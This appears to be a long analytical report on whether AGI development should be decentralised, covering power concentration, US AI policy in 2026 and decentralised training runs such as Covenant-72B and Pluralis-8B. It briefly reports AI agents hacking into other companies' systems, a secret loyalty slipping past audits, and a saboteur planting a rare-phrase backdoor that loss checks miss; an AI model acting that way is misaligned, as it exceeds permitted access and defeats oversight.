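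This case depends heavily on whether those in control can be held accountable. Five companies are easy to regulate, but they can also lobby together, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation. If the danger comes from the government itself, no regulator has authority over it. The case is therefore strongest in a country with independent courts and a legislature willing to act. It offers little reassurance to people living under a dictatorship, or to people abroad who have no vote where the companies are based.

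### One Western project or several

If a few developers are easier to control than many, a single developer might be better still. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, examines that idea by comparing one project with several on racing, security and the concentration of power. Forethought also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two works are not independent assessments of the danger of concentrated power.

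Forethought expects a single project to reduce racing somewhat within the West, because it would have no Western rival to beat. The reduction could be small, since teams within one project may still compete and regulation could restrain racing between several projects. Rivals can also improve safety by exposing one another's failures or by publishing research that makes them look responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict, and Forethought concludes that it could be good or bad overall. A single project could combine all the West's compute and gain a larger lead, which would let it slow down later to work on safety. But China might merge its own projects in response or try to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bureaucracy could also slow the single project. And a government that had justified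 the project as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause when pausing would be most useful.

On the concentration of power, Forethought is more confident that a single project would make things worse. The project would have more resources than any one company has now, and fewer outside experts would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less need to sell its best systems, because no competitor would be selling anything similar, so the rest of the world would have worse AI. It would also be closer to the government, because the president has limited attention and could give far more of it to one project than to each of five.

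The project could be designed to reduce these problems. Private companies might adapt its models and compete to sell access, while the law barred the project from political lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought replies that these safeguards would depend on policy. Competition forces companies to sell good products to survive, but a monopoly can stop following rules once it is powerful enough to ignore the people who wrote them.

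A single project would have fewer systems to defend than several would, and the government would probably protect it better. It would also be a more valuable target and might attract serious attacks sooner. If it grew larger than all the separate projects combined, it could have more staff and buildings for spies to infiltrate. Forethought thinks a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but that China would try harder to steal them. The project might therefore be better protected against criminals and small states than against China.

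Forethought's best guess is that centralising AGI development in a single project is "probably net bad", because it would concentrate power. It is much more confident that nobody should be sure centralising would be good. Its guess could be wrong for several reasons, including that only a single project might be secure enough, or that the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might be larger than it thinks. Its researchers put the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% might reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship to get a slower and more careful project, if a single project really would be slower.

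They also think the quality of either arrangement matters more than the choice between the two. Several companies under careful regulation could be much safer than one badly designed state project, and the reverse is also possible.

Advocates of decentralisation can use Forethought's argument about power, but not its whole conclusion. Forethought examines an alternative in which a handful of companies keep their weights private and work closely with the US government. Its confidence that several projects could be secure enough depends on the government protecting them or forcing them to protect themselves. Neither would work for a project that publishes its weights. By Forethought's reasoning, moving from one project to five reduces the concentration of power but weakens security somewhat, and moving from five to an open network could weaken it far more.

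### Other remedies

Even if concentration is dangerous, decentralisation follows only if no less drastic remedy would work. There are at least four other remedies.

Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 plan would give the public a half stake in AI companies. Its main effect would be on income. If the companies paid out $1 trillion a year, the public's half would come to roughly $1,500 for each person in the United States. The other 96% of humanity would get no share unless the plan included them.

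The effect on power depends on who votes the public's shares. If the president appoints these people, the plan moves the government closer to the companies, which would help anyone planning to seize power from inside the government. If citizens elect them, or hold the shares directly, this risk is smaller. In either case, whoever votes the public's shares would have exactly half the votes, so they could block a decision but could not pass one that all the other owners opposed.

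Kulveit and colleagues worry more generally about redistribution. A government that lives on taxes depends on its citizens, but that dependence is reversed when citizens live on government payments, and the government can then pressure them to behave. The plan could solve an economic problem while leaving people even more reliant on the state's good behaviour. Shares that nobody can take away would be safer than payments the government can stop, but owning wealth doesn't guarantee keeping power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

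The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have proposed that public bodies run their own AI models. People would then have an alternative to models built for profit, and voters would have some influence over what the public models refuse to do. These models would not need to replace commercial ones. But a public model would do little to prevent a seizure of power if it was much weaker than the best private one, and a government could use it for propaganda unless its managers were independent.

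Antitrust law can block mergers, punish companies that conspire against customers and, in extreme cases, break a company up. Forethought mentions it only briefly, as one reason why AGI development need not end in a monopoly. Antitrust law works better against some of the four dangers than others. Competition authorities are used to dealing with mergers, such as one that puts two of three leading developers under one owner, but not with a company that secretly keeps its best system for itself, since it may not have done anything in any market. Cases also take years, which could be too slow if AI progress is fast. An agreement among developers to slow down for safety can also look like collusion, which antitrust law forbids.

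The fourth remedy is to keep several strong companies in competition. This is close to what Naam wants, and Forethought gives some reasons to think it is possible. Suppose training an AGI costs $100 billion and the market brings in $250 billion. Two companies that split the market equally would earn $125 billion each and cover their costs, while three would earn about $83 billion each and lose money. High training costs therefore make it likely that there will be few developers, though not necessarily only one.

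A leader might still get far ahead if its AI began to improve itself. Forethought suggests making the leader sell cheap access to models close to its best, and making it sell rival projects the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more processing power. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, rivals could always buy a model about a year behind the leader's. A year's delay would be too long on Goertzel's timetable, but if progress were slower, the policy could keep rivals close to the leader without giving the weights to everyone.

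Together, these remedies considerably weaken the argument that the danger of concentrated control calls for decentralisation. Competition and outside inspection deal with much of the danger that one company will seize power, and public models offer some choice of values. But the remedies all fail if a government controls all the companies in its country or the companies collude, because each relies on a government willing to restrain powerful people, including its own leaders. Decentralisation is easier to justify as protection in those cases than as the best arrangement for a country whose institutions work.

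### The US government in autumn 2026

The US government chose a voluntary agreement with the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems work as intended. They also promised to try to keep their systems from hacking in unintended ways, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

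These promises may make accidents less likely, but they don't limit anyone's power. An auditor who checks only whether a system does what its designers intended could approve a system with a secret loyalty, because the designers would have intended the loyalty.

El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that the Accord seems to have no legal force and that Trump describes it as the industry regulating itself. He has ruled out federal regulation of AI, although some industry leaders have asked for it. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) adds that voluntary commitments can still change what counts as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. The Accord could therefore matter later, for instance if a company ignored it and someone sued over the resulting harm.

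On the same day, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As Arnold & Porter explain, the two terms have the same legal meaning for now, so the new one covers even ordinary chatbots. The order gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition. Only Congress can adopt one, but a broader or narrower definition would change which products existing AI laws cover.

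On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. El Cronista lists three other members: Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael from the defence department and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

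The Force's stated task is to co-ordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead in AI, and to manage the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. El Cronista found no sign that it would enforce the Accord, and Trump did not say in his announcement what authority it would have. Clayton said it would look at existing law and consider what Congress could do. He compared its work with finance, where regulators and banks developed risk models together.

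This brings the companies closer to the president, which Forethought expected to happen more with one project than with several. It does not amount to nationalisation, because the companies keep their owners and still compete. Ferguson's position is particularly awkward because his commission enforces competition law, and he now also belongs to a body that exists to keep the leading American companies ahead.

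On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a task force of its own to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force will protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal groups and people or companies engaged in fraud. Its published aims do not mention developers or governments that use AI to gain power over everyone else. Engadget expects that the Democratic majorities elected that month will investigate what the AI companies have done over the past two years. Such an investigation could provide some of the independent scrutiny that the case for a few accountable developers requires.

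## Training a large model without a single owner

According to premise 3, many independent parties can build AGI together. The technical part of this claim is that they can train one large model on machines that they own separately and connect over the ordinary internet. Several groups have trained models this way. The most capable has 72 billion parameters, the individual numbers in a model's weights. But these runs used roughly a thousandth of a frontier model's compute or less, and one organisation usually kept control of an essential part of the process.

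### Why training needs constant communication

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. The computer measures the error in the model's predictions, called the loss, and calculates how to change every weight to reduce it. This set of changes is called the gradient. One machine would take far too long to train a large model, so developers give copies of the model to many machines and divide the text among them. After every step, the machines average their gradients and make the same change to every copy. Without this averaging, the copies would diverge into many poorly trained models.

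A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so it is about as large as the model. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes. Sending that much data once over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes

72 × 10⁹ × 16 ÷ 10⁸ = 11,520 seconds,

or about 3.2 hours. Compressing the data 100-fold cuts this to about two minutes. But a long training run can take 100,000 steps, and at two minutes a step the sending alone would last more than four months. Without compression it would last 36 years.

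Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, in the ordinary way would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

Connections within data centres are much faster. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put them at hundreds of gigabytes a second between chips in the same machine and tens of gigabytes a second between machines. At 50 gigabytes a second, the 144 gigabytes would arrive in about three seconds. People who train over the internet have to exchange less data, exchange it less often, or both.

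### Many steps between exchanges

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Participants train separately for many steps before they combine their results. One round works like this:

1. All participants start with the same weights, θ.
2. Participant i trains a copy on its own share of the data for H inner steps and ends with the weights θᵢ.
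3. Participant i calculates the difference Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ and sends it to the others.
4. Everyone averages the R differences and takes one outer step: θ_new = θ − α(Δ₁ + … + Δ_R)/R.

The number α controls the size of the outer step. Suppose one weight starts at 5.0 and two participants finish their inner steps with 4.6 and 4.8. The differences are 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3. If α is 1, the new weight is 4.7, halfway between the two results. If α is 0.65, the new weight is about 4.8. The full DiLoCo algorithm also gives the outer step momentum, so each one continues partly in the direction of earlier ones.

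With 500 inner steps, participants exchange data 500 times less often, and Epoch AI reports that Douillard and colleagues lost only a little performance at this setting. The loss grows as more people take part, because more copies of the model drift in different directions. Going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. As a naive extrapolation, Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model, assuming every further eightfold increase has the same effect.

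Prime Intellect, a company that organises distributed training, trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 using DiLoCo with 100 inner steps between exchanges. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that INTELLECT-1's participants computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then exchanged results for about 8 minutes, which means they spent 82% of the time computing. A later version of DiLoCo reduces this waiting by sending one part of the model while the rest continues to train.

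### Compressing the updates

Participants can also make each exchange smaller. Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits, and sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both discard information, but participants can recover much of it through error feedback, in which they record what they left out and add it to the next update. A small change that repeats in the same direction then builds up until it is large enough to send.

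The company Covenant AI combined all these techniques with DiLoCo's inner steps to train Covenant-72B. Its software divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, 146 times as much. The compressed update for the whole model is about 2 gigabytes.

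Participants exchanged these updates after every 30 inner steps. Lidin and colleagues report that each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so participants were computing 94.5% of the time. These figures are for 20 participants with download speeds limited to 500 megabits a second.

The numbers seem inconsistent. Each participant has to download the updates of the other 19, which come to about 37 gigabytes and take about ten minutes at 500 megabits a second. At that speed, participants could have spent at most two thirds of the time computing. The unit may be a mistake for megabytes, in which case the connections were eight times faster than stated.

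The amount each participant has to download also grows as more people join. With 200 participants, each would download about 390 gigabytes a round. A much larger network would need some machines to merge updates and pass on the result, and whoever ran those machines would gain some control over the training.

### Splitting the model

Every participant in Covenant-72B held the complete model, so each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, says that renting that much hardware costs about $50 an hour and objects that almost nobody can join. Cruz works on a rival project, but his objection is reasonable.

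The rival approach is to split the model into stages. A language model processes text through a series of layers, so one participant can hold the first few layers, another the next few, and so on. Each stage passes its intermediate results (activations) to the next, and the gradients travel back along the same route. Someone with a single gaming graphics card can then help train a model far too large to fit on it.

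Participants now have to communicate constantly, because every piece of text crosses every boundary between stages twice. In 2026, Pluralis trained a model of this kind, Pluralis-8B, with help from outside contributors. Without compression, each piece of text would have produced 4,096 × 5,120 numbers at every boundary, or 671 megabits of data, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits a second.

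Pluralis reduced the amount of data transmitted about 100-fold by changing the model. Normally, the activations for each word can vary in 5,120 independent directions. Pluralis restricted the layers so that their contributions vary in only about 51. The sender transmits 51 numbers, and the receiver can reconstruct all 5,120 exactly. However, the restriction leaves the model with 8.6 billion trainable parameters instead of about 12 billion.

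Several machines hold copies of each stage, and these copies also diverge. In an earlier run, Node0, Pluralis compressed the gradients with PowerSGD, a method that approximates a large table of numbers as the product of two much thinner tables. According to Hugging Face (2025), PowerSGD compresses gradients 10-fold to 100-fold. But the machines in Node0 still had to wait for one another at every step. In Pluralis-8B, the machines averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps while training continued, covering all the weights every 400 steps.

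Splitting a model across machines should become easier as models grow. Doubling a model's width doubles the size of its activations but roughly quadruples the calculations, which leaves more time to send each number. Avraham and colleagues therefore expect larger models to suit their system better, but they warn that newcomers take longer to download larger stages and that more stages mean more trips across the network.

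Some models contain separate "experts", only a few of which process each word. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to divide the work so that no participant has to train the whole model.

Splitting a model could also change who benefits from it. Avraham and colleagues want its value to stay with the people who trained it, so they propose networks in which no party ever holds all the weights and nobody can extract them. Contributors could then charge for using the model, but its users would lose the protection that open weights give. Pluralis-8B did not meet this standard, because Pluralis ran machines in every stage and so had access to all the weights.

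### Decentralised reinforcement learning

After a model has learned from text, developers usually improve it through reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Writing the answers takes a large share of the computing time. This work is easy to spread across strangers' machines, because each machine can work alone and send back its answers instead of a huge gradient. The machines need new weights only occasionally, since answers from a version of the model two to five training steps old are still useful.

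Prime Intellect used this method in 2025 for INTELLECT-2. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 machines took part, and that the machines writing answers used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. Prime Intellect discarded groups of answers in which none was better than the rest, because the model could learn nothing from them.

INTELLECT-2 is weaker evidence for premise 3 than its size suggests. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba had trained, and the contributors only improved it. Prime Intellect then trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

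### Slow and vanishing contributors

The machines in a data centre are nearly identical, and one company can repair them. Even so, Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A network of volunteers has to cope with machines of very different speeds whose owners may switch them off at any time.

Pluralis's software sent more work to machines that had responded quickly and skipped those that did not respond. The company required each machine to have, among other things, a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM and a download speed of 200 megabits a second. These requirements rule out phones and nearly all laptops, whose spare capacity Goertzel hopes to use.

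During the 40-day Pluralis-8B training run, contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. The weights a newcomer downloaded were usually out of date by the time the download finished, so the newcomer spent 400 steps only receiving averages from other machines, then 100 steps processing text without influencing the shared model. These 500 steps took roughly seven hours, at about 50 seconds each.

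The system handled departures well. A large group left at about the same time, around step 40,000, which disturbed the loss, but it recovered within a few thousand steps. In a test with a smaller model, Avraham and colleagues deliberately made machines fail and found that learning slowed substantially when fewer than about 85% of them completed the averaging. In the public run, a machine that failed in two of three consecutive rounds removed itself.

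### Dishonest contributors and the cost of checking them

A contributor might submit random numbers to collect a reward, copy someone else's work or try to damage the model. Cruz says that when his project opened a training run for a 15-billion-parameter model to the public in June 2025, the run collapsed almost immediately because of overload and attacks.

Covenant AI pays contributors through a blockchain and decides whose work to use with a system called Gauntlet. A validator, a machine that checks contributors' work, measures the model's loss before and after applying a contributor's update, using small samples of both the text assigned to that contributor and other text. If the update helps more on the other text, the contributor has probably copied someone or skipped the work, and receives a negative score. Covenant AI's software also rescales each update so that an abnormally large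 one can't dominate the average.

Pluralis relies more on controlling who joins. Its admission service checks that newcomers are running unmodified software and gives them credentials that expire, so the company can exclude someone by refusing to renew theirs. Contributors send in their weights, but only Pluralis's own machines average them.

Repeating every contributor's work would double the computing needed for training. Gauntlet's test needs much less, because measuring the loss on a piece of text takes only about a third of the computing that training on it does. In each round of Covenant-72B, a contributor trained on 192 × 30 = 5,760 pieces of text. Suppose the validator tested 50 of those pieces and 50 others, both before and after the update. These 200 measurements would take as much computing as training on 67 pieces, or about 1.2% of the contributor's work. Gauntlet also tests only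 some contributors in each round, which reduces the computing further.

Unused work is probably a larger expense. An average of 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round, but the run used updates from only 16.9, so about 31% of submissions had no effect on the model. Some of this was deliberate, because Covenant AI wanted spare contributors ready to replace anyone who left. At Cruz's price of $50 an hour per machine, the 7.5 machines whose work went unused would have cost about $375 an hour.

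Occasional checks can catch persistent cheats. If an auditor repeats a random 5% of a contributor's rounds, the probability of catching someone who cheats in every round is 1 − 0.95ⁿ after n rounds, or 64% after 20 rounds and 95% after 60. But the threat of detection deters cheating only if the cheat has something to lose, such as a deposit or a reputation, because otherwise the same person can return under a new name.

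Sabotage is harder to detect than laziness. A contributor could try to teach the model a behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase. The loss on ordinary text would hardly change, so a test like Gauntlet's could miss it.

### The main runs

Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Compute figures marked "≈" use the standard approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens. Scores are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing gets about 25%. A dash marks a missing or inapplicable figure.

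| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants | Who could join | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 machines with 112 Nvidia H100 chips | Approved participants | 32.7; Llama 2 7B scores 41.7 |
| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect, 2025) | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning only | – | More than 800 machines | – | – |
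| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ | – | Approved participants | 24.2 |
| Node0-7.5B (Pluralis, September 2025) | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹ | – | Volunteers | – |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, report of March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 in total, about 17 at a time, with eight or more B200 chips each | Anyone with the hardware | 67.1; Llama 2 70B scores 65.6 |
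| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos, 2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 Nvidia A100 chips in five US data centres | Closed to outsiders | Stopped after about two days |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis, May–June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 contributors' machines, about 60 at a time, plus Pluralis's own | Anyone with the hardware, up to a limit | Loss slightly above a centralised run |
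| Pluralis-13B (Pluralis, September 2026) | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | ≈ 4.9 × 10²¹ | – | – | Test of a new system |

Most of these figures are the developers' own claims, but Lidin and colleagues tested their model and its rivals with the same software, so the MMLU scores are comparable. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the 2025 and September 2026 runs. It gives 531.8 billion tokens for Pluralis-8B, while the technical report gives 500 billion.

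Covenant-72B is the best evidence that strangers can train a useful model. It slightly outscored Llama 2 70B on MMLU, although Meta trained that model on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored lower than Llama on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6 against 84.3). Covenant AI then trained the model further, offline, as a chatbot. The chatbot followed instructions better than K2-Chat, a centrally trained model of similar size, but did much worse on school mathematics (63.9 against 79.0).

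These comparisons are with fairly old models. Llama 2 came out in 2023, and developers have since learned to choose better training text, which could explain some of Covenant-72B's success. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and methods make the comparison imperfect. The version of Consilience they tested did no better on MMLU than random guessing, although it has four times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, so size doesn't guarantee a good score.

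Pluralis-8B allows a cleaner comparison because Avraham and colleagues also trained the same design on the same data in a data centre. The data-centre run had only slightly lower loss, but they stopped it after 27,000 steps, while the public run continued to 60,000. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison measures the harm from the unreliable network but not from the compression. For each unit of processing power, Pluralis-8B handled 63% as many tokens as a conventional cluster training a similar model, so it needed about 1.6 times as much hardware to train at the same speed.

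In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) claims the record for model size, with a run of 107 billion parameters in July 2025. It says the connections ran at one gigabit a second and calls this standard consumer bandwidth, but that is about 17 times Epoch AI's estimate of the typical home upload speed. 0G Labs began training the model again in March 2026 and promised to publish the weights and test results when it finished. The model's size is weak evidence of its quality, and outsiders cannot yet test it.

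Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but processed only a thousandth as many tokens. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens a second, matching Covenant's 1.1 trillion would take almost four years. Cruz presents the run as a test of the system and says the team stopped it to save money. He adds that the 16 A100 chips needed for one complete copy of the model cost as little as $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant participant's eight B200s. But the eight B200s together have more than three times the advertised processing power of the 16 A100s, so Orion's lower entry price doesn't necessarily make training cheaper.

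### Who controlled the runs

Anyone with suitable hardware could apply to help train Covenant-72B or Pluralis-8B, but both runs depended on their organisers. Covenant AI chose the model and the data, and a validator decided whose updates to use. Participants exchanged the updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, which could have interrupted the training by closing their accounts.

Pluralis kept more control, since only its own machines ran the first and last stages of the model, admitted newcomers and averaged the weights. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", though they hope to remove this dependence. In Pluralis-13B, the company began letting contributors' machines pass activations directly to one another instead of through central machines.

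Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) is much more enthusiastic. It describes Pluralis-8B as the work of thousands of graphics processors and claims that developers have answered every major objection to decentralised training. According to the technical report, however, the training used 330 contributors' machines, with about 60 running at once. Pluralis set that limit itself and turned away about two thirds of the 612 internet addresses from which people tried to join. It had more willing contributors than it could use well, because each additional copy of a stage makes the averaging slower and less reliable.

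### How far behind the frontier these runs are

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that the internet's limited bandwidth probably won't prevent training at frontier scale. INTELLECT-1 used fairly basic methods, and Epoch AI calculates that stronger compression alone could allow a model eight times larger. A larger model also needs more text, so training it well would take about 64 times as much compute. Nobody has tested many of these methods together at that scale, and some may fail.

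Finding enough compute is the greater difficulty. Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Decentralised training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier training about fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close after

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5 years.

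Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, which means decentralised training would not catch up before 2030.

The speed gap between decentralised training and frontier data centres may be wider than Epoch AI estimated. It put the network training Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. But the technical report implies that contributors together processed about 200 million tokens every 21 minutes, or about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, which would make the network about 4,000 times slower. Epoch AI may have used the machines' theoretical capacity or included machines that weren't contributing.

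At the speed in the technical report, the Covenant network would take about 220 years to complete a training run with 1,000 times Covenant-72B's compute. To finish in 100 days, it would need roughly 13,500 participants with eight B200 chips each. At Cruz's price, renting their machines would cost about $1.6 billion. Each participant would also have to download about 27 terabytes of updates every round unless Covenant AI changed the design.

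Epoch AI looked at other networks to judge how much compute volunteers and small investors might supply. At its peak, Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, could have provided about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough for a model of GPT-4's generation but not for one at the frontier in 2025. Bitcoin's network has equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have been enough for a frontier model in 2025. But miners bought that equipment expecting to earn money from it, and a training network would have to offer a similar incentive.

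Epoch AI infers from these comparisons that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and could keep growing rapidly for another three to six years. It still thinks the networks are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of compute this decade. Large companies could supply that much, but they have little reason to train over the internet when they can afford more efficient data centres.

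The runs of 2026 haven't grown fast enough to catch up. Twenty-fold growth from the largest run in Epoch AI's range would mean a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that, and the later runs in the table used even less. One year is too short to show that the trend has ended, especially since Pluralis and Macrocosmos were testing new systems rather than trying to build the best possible model.

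A decentralised project can be useful without matching the frontier. Epoch AI expects such projects to produce larger open models, which would help people who want an alternative to a company's chatbot. But Goertzel hopes to reach AGI before the large companies do. If AGI requires frontier amounts of compute, decentralised training is unlikely to achieve it by 2029, so his plan depends on finding a design that needs far less.

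## Whether the race is still open

According to premise 2, the race to build AGI is not settled in favour of a few companies or states. It could be settled because someone has already built AGI, because someone has a lead that nobody can catch, or because whoever gets there first will keep control even after others catch up. Each possibility needs its own evidence. For example, a test score can help to show whether AGI exists, but it is weak evidence of how long the model's maker will stay ahead.

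### Claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He was less definite before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he expected most people's threshold for AGI to fall between the model before Astra and the one after it. He said OpenAI had once imagined a single moment that everyone would recognise, but people turned out to have their own definitions.

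On 6 September, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts this as Huang's third such announcement. In March, Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. His September post did not mention that test, and nobody has shown that Astra could pass it. TechSpot reports that he had also called the AGI milestone senseless on a recent earnings call.

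Huang has a financial interest in claiming that AGI has arrived, because Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he promised hundreds of thousands more in the same post. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

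Four days after Huang's post, the AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Goertzel leads the Society and hopes to build AGI before OpenAI does, so he also has a stake in the result. But the paper is fairly cautious, and most of its evidence comes from other organisations. It points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a test, and that researchers have never agreed on one.

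The comparison has large gaps because many of the proposed tests have not been tried on Astra. For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a human in conversation, the Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. OpenAI's own reported scores are uneven. Astra got 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench.

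The best independent evidence comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that sets puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts the player in an unfamiliar game without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, which differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the games:

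- With a standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and scored 62.7%.
- With a harness that used OpenAI's own features, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, and scored 99.9%.

With OpenAI's features, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life, and it thinks a real AGI should also be able to solve them with the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop as writing "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

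Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a stricter test. They listed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of general intelligence. The tasks Roytburg cites include mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Few educated adults could write that screenplay, so Forrester's complaint that critics keep raising the standard towards superintelligence has some merit.

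But critics are also right that tests can mislead. Before Astra's release, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people mistake high scores for flexibility in the real world. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that an earlier model, GPT-5.6, had moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify, but that he had to supervise it for three hours.

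Halperin also looks for signs of AGI in financial markets. As a rule of thumb, he expects each extra percentage point of economic growth to add about a point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. If investors expected AGI to raise growth by five points, real rates should rise by about five. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on AI, but Astra's release added little to them. Investors may be wrong about AGI, as they have been about other technologies.

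Nobody has shown that Astra can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can, though someone with a looser definition could reasonably say that AGI has arrived. Calling Astra AGI wouldn't settle the race, because other developers could still build their own. The outcome depends largely on what the first developer can do before others succeed. Goertzel expects a significantly superhuman system within a year of the first human-level one, so if Astra is AGI, his theory implies a significantly superhuman system by September 2027.

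### Money, chips and automated research

The simplest reason to think nobody can catch the leaders is how much they spend. Roytburg reports that the largest technology companies spend around 2% of GDP a year on capital investment. In an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, that is about $600 billion. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas, over 700 times as many as the contributors to Covenant-72B used at once.

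Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, compares AI with the history of computers. In the 1970s computers shrank from huge machines owned by institutions to ones small enough to keep at home. AI is moving the other way, because developers have found that more chips, data and power make models more intelligent. The few who can afford such systems might capture all their economic value. The essay treats this concentration as a possible default that people and legislators can still change.

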